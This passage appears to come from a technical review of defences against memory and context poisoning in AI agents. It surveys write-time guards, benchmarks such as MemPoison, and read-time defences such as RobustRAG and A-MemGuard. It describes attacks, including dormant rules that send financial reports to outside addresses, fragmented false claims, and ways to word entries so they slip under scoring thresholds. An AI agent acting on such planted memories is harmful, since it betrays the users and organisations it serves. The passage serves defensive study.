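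A program can compare labels exactly, but a model usually has to decide what kind of statement a sentence is. AM-Sentry, the defence that *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes against its GhostWriter attack, shows how much can depend on that decision. In one version, a model acting as judge gives each proposed memory four scores between 0 and 1: o for its origin, r for its reliability, t for its type and u for its future usefulness. A program then calculates

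usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

and stores the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. With the scores that the researchers suggest for each type and origin, vulnerability comes out as follows:

| Type of memory | User | Internal email | Client email | Untrusted email | Unknown origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
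| Workflow | 0 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Preference | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Contact details | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only three of the 25 combinations reach 0.6. The planted policy would score 0.56 and pass if the judge classified it as a workflow from an untrusted sender. It would also pass the usefulness test if the judge rated it essential, even with a reliability score of zero. A colleague's new email address, which the researchers use as an example of an attack, scores at most 0.1.

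The rule gives almost no protection against a compromised source. An attacker who takes over a colleague's email account can send a direct instruction that scores only 0.2. GhostWriter's threat model includes insiders such as employees, contractors and vendors who know the names and projects that make a message convincing.

AM-Sentry's strictest version uses a checklist of seven items, with high scores for safe memories. The most important item is whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour, for example by redirecting messages or leaking information. A score below 0.6 there means rejection, whatever the other scores are. The program combines the other six into

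F = 0.6 × (sensitivity + source) / 2 + 0.4 × (contradiction + instruction + verifiability + justification) / 4

and rejects the memory if F is below 0.4. A second judge then looks at the scores and the source information for signs that the text manipulated the first judge.

A payment rule can clearly change what an agent does, so the first item should stop the planted policy. The other six items are a weak backup, because if the judge missed the danger and gave full marks for everything except source and verifiability, F would be 0.6 and the policy would go on to the second judge.

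### How well AM-Sentry worked

The researchers wrote 16 scenarios in which an attacker sends an office assistant an email or a calendar invitation. They wrote each message in two versions, one with orders and one with polite requests or false statements. They tested the scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models, after filling the memories with a simulated working week.

The input filter PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the messages phrased as orders but only 6% of the polite ones. DataFilter, another input filter, caught none of either kind. The researchers therefore focused on polite messages when they tested AM-Sentry.

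AM-Sentry's simplest version, which asks a model only whether a memory would be useful, admitted about 97% of the poison with GPT-5.4-mini and 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The version with four scores rejects few combinations of them, so it still admitted at least 70% with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The checklist version admitted an average of 15% with GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that had trouble with the format. When the researchers added a second screen at retrieval, the attacks' average end-to-end success rate fell below 12% for the three larger models and to 20% for Llama.

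The improvement from the four scores to the checklist suggests that it helps to check what a memory would cause the agent to do, not only how useful or trustworthy it looks. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers chose the weights by intuition and none of their attackers knew about the defence. The judge model also rates the source, so an email that merely looks internal might get a high score. A source label from the mail server would be harder to fake.

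### Comparing the claim with existing memories

The guard can also search the store, which an input filter normally has no access to. Suppose the assistant already has a memory from the finance department that every invoice needs two approvals. The web page contradicts it, so at least one claim is wrong or out of date.

A contradiction alone doesn't show that the new claim is false, because companies do change their policies. The guard should keep the finance department's rule in force, since it has the better source, and treat the new claim as unresolved. If the guard let the latest entry replace the older one, an attacker could override the rule by adding a false entry. AM-Sentry's checklist gives contradictions little weight, as a memory that contradicts several others loses at most 0.1 of its final score.

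If the store holds nothing about invoice approvals, the comparison finds no conflict and the planted claim passes. The guard then needs some other basis for flagging the claim.

### Requiring independent support

A guard can treat a new claim as an observation until something else supports it. In *Before It Persists*, Pandey (2026) builds this idea into SAGE-Mem, a memory layer for agents that handle images as well as text. SAGE-Mem first stores an observation as evidence. It promotes the observation to belief, which the agent may later treat as reliable, only if the observation has enough independent support and nothing conflicts with it. Another check takes provenance into account when the agent retrieves memories.

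Under this rule, the supplier's claim about approvals enters the evidence store and stays there. Neither a second page on the supplier's website nor the assistant's own summary of the first page would count as independent support. The guard can detect that they share a source only if the source labels are still attached. An input filter that reads one page at a time can't make this check because it has no other text to compare the page with.

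Pandey tested the system on two sets of attacks. LoCoMo-Adv plants unsupported claims in long conversations that include images. MM-BrowseComp-Adv attacks an agent while it browses, through the text of web pages, words inside pictures and the captions a vision model writes for those pictures. BrowseGuard is a version of the write policy for browsing, and MMA is a baseline that acts only at retrieval. The last column shows how well the agent completed its legitimate tasks during the attacks.

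| Test | Defence | Poison written | Poison retrieved | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | MMA | 100% | 15.8% | 0.655 |
| Conversations | RSum | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.410 |
| Conversations | SAGE-Mem | 0.4% | ≤ 0.2% | 0.418 |
| Browsing, five attacks | MMA | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Browsing, five attacks | SAGE-Mem | 25.5% | 56.4% | 0.198 |
| Browsing, five attacks | BrowseGuard-Extended | 3.7% | 36.9% | 0.095 |
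| Browsing, two attacks | SAGE-Mem | 64.5% | 55.2% | 0.175 |
| Browsing, two attacks | Source-based trust only | 33.3% | 83.0% | 0.021 |
| Browsing, two attacks | BrowseGuard | ≤ 0.3% | ≤ 0.2% | 0.153 |

The "≤" marks tests in which no attack succeeded. Pandey applies the rule of three, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n when no attack succeeds in n trials. An upper limit of 0.2% corresponds to about 1,500 trials.

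SAGE-Mem kept nearly all the poison out of the conversations, but the agent's score on legitimate tasks fell by about a third. The conference abstract of *Before It Persists* reports a slightly different run, in which no poison was written and the score fell from 0.642 to 0.460. RSum, another method in the comparison, blocked as many writes and did almost as well on legitimate tasks. The results therefore support being strict about writes in general more clearly than they support SAGE-Mem's particular rule.

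Browsing was harder to protect. In the last three rows, the attacker tries to overwrite a correct answer in memory, and SAGE-Mem's general rule let through nearly two-thirds of these attempts. Trusting entries by source alone let through a third and left the agent almost useless. BrowseGuard blocked all 388 attempts, both direct and reworded. According to the abstract, legitimate performance was 0.155 under attack and 0.160 without one, a small drop from an already low score.

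The extended BrowseGuard let only 3.7% of the poison from the wider set of browsing attacks into memory, but poison still affected 36.9% of retrievals. This may be because a single stored entry can be retrieved in many searches.

Counting sources is also not enough to verify the supplier's claim. If ten unrelated websites agreed on the price of a chair, the assistant would be right to believe them, but those websites have no authority over how the company pays its bills. A guard that requires independent support must require it from someone with authority over the subject, so it still depends on the write policy.

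### Storing, quarantining or asking

By this stage, the guard has found that the supplier's claim came from the web, falls outside the write policy, conflicts with a better source and has no independent support. It could reject the claim. It could also quarantine it, which would keep the entry out of the agent's searches but preserve it as evidence for investigators. If the same page had only listed a price, the guard could have stored the price with a label showing it came from the web.

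Rejecting a write does little if the agent can write to the store some other way. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory*, an ICML paper, proposes a design in which the program that runs the agent holds no credentials for the store, so every update has to go through a single gate. The design also ties what the agent sees next to the gate's verdict, because rejected text can still influence the agent's next step even if it never reaches memory.

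The gate also has to cover every route by which content gets written. In its developer guidance, Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns against checking content only at public entry points and skipping tool outputs, messages between agents and the consolidation of old memories.

When the other checks disagree, the guard can ask a person, but people often approve things without reading them. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a case Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code and named MemoryTrap. (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks.) A developer copies a software project and lets the agent help with it. The agent notices some packages are missing and offers to install them, and the developer agrees. The malicious content then spreads from the project to the agent's lasting memory and global settings, where it can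 affect other projects even after a restart.

The developer in this case approved an installation but was never asked about a change to memory. Reading the request more carefully might not have helped. Installing a package can run code that edits files directly, so a guard on only the agent's memory tool could also miss the write. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from Claude Code's system prompt, which reduced the memories' authority over the model but didn't add a check on what gets written.

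A useful approval request would show the exact entry, its source and what it would allow. It should come from the software and not from the model's reply, since Rehberger's Gemini attack worked by having the model ask an innocent question and treat the answer as consent. It should go to someone who can answer it, such as the finance department for the number of approvals an invoice needs, which the employee comparing furniture may not know. If the guard requests approval for every preference and price, people will soon click yes by habit, so it makes sense to save these requests for entries that affect money, access or private data.

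### Summaries and procedures

New procedures and summaries made during compaction need extra care, because the text that enters memory doesn't exist until the model writes it. If the assistant in the example summarises its furniture research at the end of the day, the payment claim could end up in the summary beside the employee's real instructions.

A compaction filter changes what the summariser receives. It can leave out web pages and other tool results, or have the model summarise each source separately and keep the labels. It can also count a claim only once when one source repeats it, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the same claim.

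Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* describes a simple guard in Biotrackr, a personal health-tracking agent. Biotrackr saves the user's messages, the agent's replies and the names of the tools it used, but not the tools' raw results. This keeps a poisoned result out of the store unless the agent repeats it in a reply. Agents often do, which is how false preferences still reached the separate memory manager in the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues. So the guard also has to treat a reply based on a web page as partly web text.

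Procedures deserve the strictest check. HERMES saves new skills without inspection, but a guard could keep each one as a draft until a person or a separate program has reviewed it. The reviewer would see the source of every step, the addresses the skill contacts, and the permissions it needs. If the assistant turned its work on the supplier's invoice into a skill, the reviewer would see that the step skipping the second approval came from a web page.

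Later revisions need the same review. Dash and colleagues warn that later steps in a skill may depend on a planted step, which makes it harder to remove without breaking the rest. A reviewer who sees only the latest change could easily miss a harmful step from the first version.

### Undoing a bad write

No guard catches everything, so the system also needs a way to undo a write. The simplest method is to take regular snapshots of the whole memory and restore one from before the poisoning. Lin and colleagues note that this works without tracking which entry came from which. But someone has to work out when the poisoning happened, and restoring a snapshot also deletes everything the agent has legitimately learned since it was taken.

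Provenance allows a more precise repair. If every entry lists its sources, an operator can find the supplier's page, remove the note based on it, and then remove the summaries and skills that used the note. The repair is only as complete as the labels, because the clean-up would miss a summary that lost its label when the model rewrote it.

Lin and colleagues list five requirements for a well-governed memory: authorised writes, visible provenance, retrieval limited to the right people, verified deletion and rollback. Rollback can conflict with deletion, because restoring an old snapshot may bring back personal information that a user has since asked the company to erase. An operator therefore has to keep a record of deletions outside the snapshots and repeat those deletions after each restoration.

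### What OWASP recommends

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 experts to publish a list of the ten most critical security risks for AI agents. The sixth entry, ASI06, is Memory & Context Poisoning. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites the attack on Gemini's memory as an example.

The entry contains nine guidelines, which Velida quotes one by one. Three of them apply directly to writing:

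- Scan every new memory and model output for malicious or sensitive content before storing it.
- Record where each entry came from, and look for suspicious updates or an unusual number of them.
- Don't let an agent automatically save its own output as trusted memory.

The other guidelines deal mostly with storage, retrieval and recovery. They include encryption, minimal access rights, separation between users and sessions, authenticated sources, and expiry dates for memories that nobody has verified. Developers should also test their systems with attacks, keep snapshots and have a person review high-risk actions. Before a high-impact memory reaches the agent, it should pass two separate checks, such as a provenance score and a tag showing that a person has verified it.

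This checklist is reasonable and covers most of the designs described above. The advice to scan content is the weakest part if developers take it to mean searching for suspicious words. Velida's sample scanner looks for phrases about ignoring earlier instructions and terms such as "credit card", none of which appear in the supplier's claim.

The guideline on an agent's own output is more useful but harder to follow. It would stop the assistant from turning a web page into a trusted company policy just by summarising it. But agents with experience memory learn by saving what they did, so a complete ban on saving their own output would prevent them from learning this way. Because the guideline applies only to what is saved as trusted, the agent can still save its own output with a low trust level, and other evidence can raise that level later.

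A free tool that carries OWASP's name puts some of this into practice. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), the tool runs a series of detectors, applies its policies separately, labels entries by type of source, and can restore earlier snapshots. Its benchmark consists of 40 hand-picked attacks. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. An attacker could also study the tool's public code and write something quite unlike any of the 40.

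## Which attacks get past a write-time check?

A write-time check is most likely to miss attacks whose harm doesn't show in any single entry when the system stores it. An attacker can spread a false claim over several entries that each look harmless, or plant a rule that matters only when a particular situation comes up later.

Gao, Xia and colleagues released the benchmark *MemPoison* (unrelated to the attack of the same name) in July 2026. It tests both methods with 1,227 cases at three levels. The researchers ran the cases on ten models and three kinds of memory store, first without protection and then with twelve defences.

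### Three levels of poison

| Level | Example | Cases | Corrupted answers, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful record | A message says that the company's production service has moved to a new address, which belongs to the attacker | 353 | 45.37% |
| Fragments that combine | Three separate remarks mention that the company has two systems for releasing software, that the new one is faster, and where to find the new one | 253 | 51.73% |
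| Dormant record | A rule tells the agent to send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside "audit" address | 621 | 76.72% |

The dormant record's trigger is an ordinary event, so this attacker, unlike AgentPoison's, doesn't have to get a strange phrase into anyone's request.

Gao and colleagues describe the first level as poison that a check can recognize as malicious at write time. Yet their example is a plain false fact with no command in it. Dash and colleagues would call it a weak-signal attack, since it closely resembles their false network policy. The dormant example is an outright instruction, so it is probably closer to Dash and colleagues' strong-signal attacks. Dash and colleagues' benchmark classifies attacks by how the text reads, while Gao and colleagues' benchmark classifies them by how many entries the harm needs and when it appears.

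The surviving first-level cases may also be subtler than that level's description suggests. Human reviewers rejected 1,007 of 2,575 candidate cases. Most of the rejected cases were single records, often rejected because the text was too explicit or too easy to detect.

### What happens without a defence

Each case starts with correct background memories. The poison then arrives in a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another agent, and a later request tests whether the poison has any effect. Of the three memory stores, one keeps whole chunks of text, another splits them into single facts, and the third keeps the original text along with notes and summaries. For each request, the system fetches the three records that share the most words with it.

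Without a defence, poison corrupted 62.55% of answers on average. The rate ranged from 54.67% for GPT-4o to 66.87% for the newer GPT-5. Splitting text into facts lowered the rate from 67.91% for whole chunks to 56.58%, probably because it separated parts of the poison.

These are end-to-end rates, but the undefended system stores every planted entry automatically, whereas OpenClaw stored only about 8% of the planted facts in MPBench. The undefended rates therefore show the effect of poisoned entries once they are stored, but give little indication of how often an agent would choose to save them.

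The scoring may also inflate the rates. A program labels an answer as corrupted if its words match the attacker's target much better than they match the correct answer. Two people checked a sample of 800 answers. Among the answers they agreed on, the program labelled all 193 corrupted ones as corrupted, but it did the same to 63 that they considered ambiguous. This should matter less for comparisons between defences, since the same program scored them all.

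### Which defences worked best?

The table gives the share of corrupted answers under each defence, sorted from the lowest overall rate to the highest. The last column shows how often the agent answered correctly when nobody had poisoned its memory.

| Defence | One record | Fragments | Dormant | Overall | Correct without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined defence | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% | 93.77% |
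| Model judge | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% | 93.81% |
| Consistency check | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% | 93.71% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.64% | 29.30% | 35.09% | 26.30% | 93.20% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% | 27.27% | 92.98% |
| PromptGuard | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% | 27.65% | 93.27% |
| EraseAndCheck | 10.78% | 30.49% | 36.12% | 27.67% | 93.12% |
| Adjusted perplexity filter | 20.72% | 28.12% | 36.97% | 30.47% | 93.15% |
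| Input moderation | 14.74% | 31.63% | 39.63% | 30.82% | 93.60% |
| Novelty filter | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 43.39% | 94.02% |
| Source-weighted retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% | 93.98% |
| Plain perplexity filter | 50.92% | 45.57% | 69.34% | 59.14% | 61.28% |
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% | 94.40% |

The consistency check compares each new entry with the memories already stored. It cut corruption by about 89% for single records, 56% for fragments and 64% for dormant records. With the check in place, fragments and dormant records still corrupted about a quarter of answers, roughly five times the rate for single records.

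Yang and colleagues cite the benchmark as showing that write-time filters, which check entries one by one, admit records that later turn harmful. The benchmark does show this, but the two defences in the same table that prevented the most harm on their own, the judge and the consistency check, both work at write time.

The judge's results also complicate the idea that each level is harder to stop than the last. The judge is a small Qwen model that receives the proposed entry, a label for its source and a summary of existing memory. It cut corruption from single records by 73% and from dormant records by 75%. A record can be dormant and still easy to spot, because a rule to secretly copy financial reports to an outsider looks suspicious whatever the day of the month.

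Several of the other defences were designed to screen prompts, but the researchers used them to screen records before storage. PromptGuard, for example, is a classifier for prompt injections. SmoothLLM changes a few characters at random and checks whether the verdict holds, and EraseAndCheck removes suspicious passages and then checks what remains. Along with input moderation and memory sanitisation, they cut corruption from single records by 68% to 82%. This is surprising because similar filters did badly on the false facts in MPBench.

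The thresholds may explain part of this. Gao and colleagues chose thresholds that aimed to accept 85% of the harmless memories in a separate calibration set, so a filter could reject about one in seven. PromptArmor wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless texts in MPBench. A filter allowed to reject more harmless text has a better chance of catching poison too.

The plain perplexity filter made single-record attacks slightly more successful. It tends to reject web addresses, settings and other technical notes, so it probably removed some correct memories that would otherwise have competed with the false ones.

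Source-weighted retrieval ranks memories from less trusted sources lower when the system fetches them. It hardly affected single or dormant records but cut corruption from fragments by two-thirds, since keeping one fragment out of the top three can be enough to stop the set from working together. The combined defence, which adds this ranking to the consistency check and the novelty filter, halved the corruption that the consistency check alone let through.

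### What the consistency check can't catch

The check uses a simple formula. For a new entry x and a trusted memory m,

risk(x, m) = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u).

Here *a* measures how many words *x* shares with a trusted memory, *s* indicates whether the two contain different identifiers, such as web domains or email addresses, and *u* indicates whether *x* contains words of change, such as "replace" or "switch". The check compares *x* with every trusted memory and rejects *x* if the highest score is above 0.58.

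Suppose the store holds the production service's correct address and a new entry says the service has moved. If a is 0.8 and both s and u are 1, the score is 0.36 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.91, and the check rejects the entry. The remark that the new release system is faster has no address and no word of change, so s and u are both 0. If a is 0.3, the remark scores 0.135 and passes.

The weights leave two large gaps. An entry with no conflicting identifier and no word that signals a change can score at most 0.45, however false it is. Karunanidhi's claim that a user had 15 playlists rather than 20 would probably pass for this reason. An entry that shares no words with any trusted memory can score at most 0.55, even if it contains the attacker's address. The check works best when the store already holds the correct answer, as it does in these cases.

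An attacker who knew the formula could reword an entry to stay below the threshold. The benchmark's cases are fixed, so its results don't show how well the check would work against such an attacker.

### Could the check accept a true update?

The main results can't show whether the defences distinguish false updates from true ones. The only entries that arrive after the background memories are parts of attacks, and they appear only in the poisoned runs. The consistency check, the novelty filter and the combined defence also admit the background memories automatically, so an agent using any of them could answer the clean questions correctly even if the defence rejected every later entry.

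Gao and colleagues tested a rule that rejects every update. They removed information needed for the task from the background and supplied it later as a legitimate update. With this rule, poison corrupted only 3.70% of answers, a lower rate than with any defence in the table, but the agent correctly answered only 2.20% of questions that required the new information.

No corresponding accuracy is reported for the consistency check or the judge. Words such as "replace" and a changed address raise an entry's risk score, but a company that really moves its service would announce it in much the same way. The clean accuracy of around 94% is therefore weak evidence that these defences would be convenient to use.

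The reject-everything rule also provides a rough baseline. It stores no poison, so its 3.70% presumably reflects answers that match the attacker's target by accident or through scoring errors. The tests differ, but the consistency check's 4.77% for single records is close to that baseline, so the check may have little room to improve on single records.

### Removing memories to find the cause

To find out how the three kinds of poison work, Gao and colleagues removed planted memories from the retrieved set, ran the same request again, and compared the results. They call this counterfactual method mechanistic influence decomposition.

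Let p(M) be a score for how closely the answer matches the attacker's target when the model receives the set of memories M. The effect of a single record i is

Δ_i = p(M) − p(M without i).

Removing the planted record halved the average score for first-level attacks, from 0.532 to 0.266, and 95.7% of the corrupted answers became correct.

For fragments, the researchers removed two records together and compared the joint effect, Δ_ij, with the separate effects:

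Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − Δ_ij.

If each fragment adds to the harm independently, Ω is zero. If the harm needs both, removing either one reduces it as much as removing both, so Ω equals Δ_ij. If either is enough alone, removing just one changes nothing and Ω is negative. The average joint effect was 0.478 and the average Ω was 0.176, so on average these attacks fall between independent and fully dependent fragments.

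By those averages, removing one fragment had about two-thirds of the effect of removing both. A guard that stops only one fragment can prevent much of the harm, even if it never detects the whole attack. When the researchers removed both fragments, 88.9% of the corrupted answers became correct.

For dormant records, they measured the effect of removing the record in its trigger situation and in an ordinary one, then subtracted:

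shift = Δ(trigger) − Δ(ordinary).

The effect was 0.414 in the trigger situation. Subtracting the shift of 0.242 leaves an effect of about 0.172 in ordinary situations. This suggests that many of the records weren't fully dormant, although Gao and colleagues describe them as harmless until their trigger appears. Some of the effect in ordinary situations could come from harmless changes in wording, because the score counts shared words. In the trigger situation, removing the record corrected 92.2% of the corrupted answers.

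The researchers also deleted the poison from the store itself and let the system search again, so that other memories could take its place. At every level, over 90% of the corrupted answers became correct. An operator who can find the poisoned entries can therefore undo most of the damage in these tests, but the researchers could find them easily only because they had planted them.

### Where each attack stopped

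The researchers also traced how far each attack got under the write-time defences. The poison could fail to enter the store, enter but not be retrieved, be retrieved without influencing the answer, or influence the answer.

The defences blocked 40.19% of single records, while 25.79% influenced the answer. Fragments most often failed at retrieval. In 38.59% of cases, every fragment entered the store but the search didn't return them all. When it did, they influenced the answer 83.6% of the time. Dormant records had the highest overall success rate, with 47.16% influencing the answer.

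These figures average strong and weak defences, so they understate what the best defences can block. They also count any fall in the score after removal as influence, even if the original answer wasn't corrupted. They help show where attacks fail, but they don't predict how many would succeed against a particular guard.

The audit suggests that fragments should be much less effective in a larger store, where they compete with more records. Gao and colleagues tested this on the memory system Mem0 with GPT-5 and no defence. When the system searched by embeddings alone, fragments corrupted 38% of answers with 50 background records and 8% with 500. The rate for dormant records fell only from 51% to 32%, since each attack needs just one entry to be retrieved. When the search also matched keywords, fragments still corrupted 41% of answers with 500 records, so a large memory isn't a reliable defence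 on its own.

### Ordinary requests that work together

An attacker can also choose the fragments so that the search is likely to return them together. *MemIncept*, an attack presented at ICML 2026, does this with queries that each look harmless. It addresses a weakness of earlier attacks, which tended to work well only when their entries looked malicious.

The attack uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of queries and keeps the better versions. A forward pass looks for queries that together lead the agent to the attacker's outcome, and a backward pass keeps them close in meaning to the requests victims are likely to make. The resulting records should be retrieved together when a victim asks a related question.

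The attack doesn't require access to the agent's internals. According to the abstract, it succeeds about as often as attacks with explicit malicious records and is hard for both automated filters and people to flag. The paper calls for defences that check how memories interact as well as whether each one looks safe.

A consistency check might not be enough to stop poisoned entries that work together. It looks for a new entry that contradicts an old one, but these entries can agree with everything in the store and still lead the agent to a bad conclusion.

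### Can true memories mislead an agent?

An attack doesn't even need false entries. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn general rules from past experiences. In three of its five kinds of attack, every experience is authentic, but the attacker influences which ones the agent keeps, the order in which it learns from them, or how widely it applies the lesson. For example, an agent might learn from several real successes that it can skip a backup on test machines, then skip it on a live one too.

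With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent made only 28.8% of later decisions correctly after learning from a misleading selection of true experiences, compared with 96.2% after learning from the full collection. The full collection also contained more evidence, so biased selection alone doesn't explain the gap. The order of the experiences also mattered. With the same experiences, the agent decided correctly 77.5% of the time when they were in random orders and 42.1% when they were in an order designed to mislead.

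The defences did little to lower the attacks' average success rate, which was 58.8% across all five kinds of attack without protection. A keyword filter left it unchanged, memory sanitisation lowered it by 0.3 percentage points, and a model judge lowered it by 1.3 points. A-MemGuard, a defence made for agent memory, lowered it by 8.2 points, mostly by countering the misleading orders.

The blind spot doesn't fully explain the judge's failure. In another of the five attacks, the researchers wrote the misleading content straight into memory, and the judge lowered the attack's success rate only from 31.7% to 30.7%. The Qwen judge did better in the MemPoison benchmark, which suggests that a judge's performance depends heavily on its instructions and the kind of poison.

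Pan and colleagues measured how agents respond to manipulated learning conditions, not how easily an outsider could create them. Choosing which experiences an agent keeps may require considerable access to the system. If an attacker can do this, a guard that verifies each experience will find nothing to reject. To detect the attack, the guard would have to test the rule the agent learned against the experiences the agent left out.

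## What do checks at reading time add, and what does protection cost?

Checks at reading time can use information that doesn't exist yet when the system writes a memory: the user's request, the other records retrieved for it, and the action the agent is about to take. For example, three remarks about software releases can each pass a write-time check, but a read-time check examines all three together, along with the request that makes them dangerous. In the MemPoison benchmark, the best defence combined write-time checks with a ranking step at retrieval.

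Read-time checks also have a weakness, which Bhowmik (2026) points out in *The Price of Safety*. They often get only a short note extracted from a message, while a write-time check can use the whole message and the speaker's identity.

| Information | At writing time | At reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and surrounding text | Available | Often lost |
| Source | Available if the system labels it on arrival | Available only if the system stored the label |
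| Related memories | Whatever a search of the store finds | The records that will influence this answer |
| The later request and any trigger in it | Unknown | Known |
| The agent's next action | Unknown | Known once the agent has a plan |

A read-time check can also catch poison that entered the store before the operator installed any defence.

### Answering from each text separately

Suppose someone asks which mountain is the highest, and two of the five retrieved texts are planted ones that name Mount Fuji. An ordinary RAG system puts all five into one prompt, where a planted text can change how the model treats the others. The CorruptRAG attack does this with planted text that describes the correct answer as outdated.

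Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each text separately and then combines the answers. A planted text can therefore change only its own answer. If two of five retrieved texts are planted to name Fuji and the three clean ones all name Everest, Everest wins by three votes to two. With three planted texts, Fuji wins by the same margin, and with five, Everest gets no votes.

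For a simple vote, the defender can calculate when the result is safe. Let v_1 be the number of clean texts that support the leading answer, v_2 the number that support the runner-up, and k′ the number of planted texts. The attacker's best move is to give every planted vote to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

v_1 − v_2 > k′.

With two planted texts among five, the margin is 3 − 0, which is greater than 2. But if one of the clean texts doesn't contain the answer, the margin falls to 2 and the vote could be tied. The CorruptRAG study found that many clean texts lack the answer, so two planted texts may often be enough to tie the vote.

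Real answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare keywords, and asks the model to answer using only the rest. Another adds up the next-word probabilities that the model predicts from each text separately. Each text can add at most 1 to a word's total, which limits a planted text's influence.

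Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on the top ten Google results for each question, with one planted text among them. With the model Mistral-7B, the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate fell from 80% to between 11% and 15% on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, and from 37% to between 7% and 12% on Natural Questions.

On RealtimeQA, the keyword version answered 72% of questions correctly under this attack, but the guarantee covered only 38%. For those questions, the researchers could prove that no single planted text, whatever it said, would make the answer wrong. When five of the ten texts were planted, the guarantee covered no questions.

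The defence took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It had little effect on accuracy on most short questions, but the keyword version lowered Mistral's score on writing biographies from 78 to 65 out of 100.

Chen and colleagues argue that this approach can hardly stop AgentPoison, because their attack can fill every place in the retrieved results with poison. They don't test the claim, but AgentPoison did fill every place in most of their tests, and PoisonedRAG filled nearly all of them on average. Xiang and colleagues designed their defence for attackers who control only a few of the results, which is a more reasonable assumption for a web search than for a small private store.

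Even one planted text can sometimes defeat a defence that takes a vote across the retrieved texts. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested five attacks against a defence modelled on RobustRAG. The paper's own single-document attack still succeeded on 43% of Natural Questions targets, 39% of HotpotQA targets and 20% of MS-MARCO targets. One version of CorruptRAG did about as well, with rates of 48%, 34% and 29%. These rates were lower than without the defence, but much higher than would be expected if four clean texts outvoted the planted one. One likely reason is again that clean texts without the answer contribute no vote.

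Equal voting also doesn't account for how trustworthy each source is. A later defence, *ReliabilityRAG*, prioritises documents from more reliable sources while keeping some of the guarantees.

### Reading the model's activations

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, look for signs of poisoning inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. RevPRAG uses these to judge whether the answer comes from planted text:

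1. Run a RAG system with clean and poisoned stores. Collect cases where the model gave the correct answer from accurate texts, and cases where it gave the attacker's answer from planted ones.
2. Record the activations at every layer for the last token of the prompt, and put them on a common scale.
3. Train a small neural network to turn each set of activations into a point, with cases of the same kind close together.
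4. Place each new case among 100 labelled examples, and give it the label of the nearest one.

Training compares three cases at a time: a starting case a, a case p of the same kind, and a case n of the other kind. With D for the distance between two points, the loss is

L = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + margin).

The loss reaches zero when n is farther from a than p is by at least the chosen margin.

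Across five open models and three datasets, RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of the correct ones. The check took about two milliseconds per answer. It doesn't need most of the retrieved texts to be clean, and it worked about equally well whether the attacker had planted one text or five.

However, the poisoned training cases have wrong answers and the clean ones have correct answers, so the detector may partly be recognising answers that conflict with what the model learned in training. The study doesn't test how the detector would treat a true but surprising document, such as an announcement that a company has just replaced its chief executive.

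As with input filters, most flags would be false if poisoning were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were poisoned, and a detector caught 98% of poisoned answers but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

RevPRAG also needs access to the model's internals. A company that runs its own open model can use it, but one that rents a closed model would have to rely on the provider. RevPRAG flags the answer but doesn't identify the text behind it, so someone still has to find the poisoned text and delete it.

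### Comparing where memories lead

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with stored advice to prioritise urgent-looking emails. The advice is reasonable until the inbox contains a phishing email designed to look urgent. A read-time check can examine how the agent would act on the advice with this inbox, while a write-time check has only the advice to examine.

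For each request, A-MemGuard retrieves several memories, four by default. The model explains separately how each memory bears on the request, and the system reduces each explanation to a chain of things and the relations between them. It then scores how much each chain differs from the others and drops any memory that scores above a threshold. For example, if three memories lead the agent to check the sender and one leads it to open the phishing email, the system drops the fourth.

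The system saves the rejected chain in a second store, called the lesson memory. Before the agent acts, it compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles a past mistake. These steps are meant to stop an agent from recording a bad decision as a success and copying it later.

Wei and colleagues tested the defence against AgentPoison with two small models and two retrievers. Each arrow in the table points from the undefended agent's result to the defended agent's result.

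| Agent, retriever and model | Poison retrieved | End-to-end success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, DPR, GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 2% | 100% → 36% | 83% → 71% |
| Health records, DPR, LLaMA 8B | 100% → 2% | 100% → 36% | 63% → 64% |
| Health records, REALM, GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 2% | 100% → 13% | 77% → 75% |
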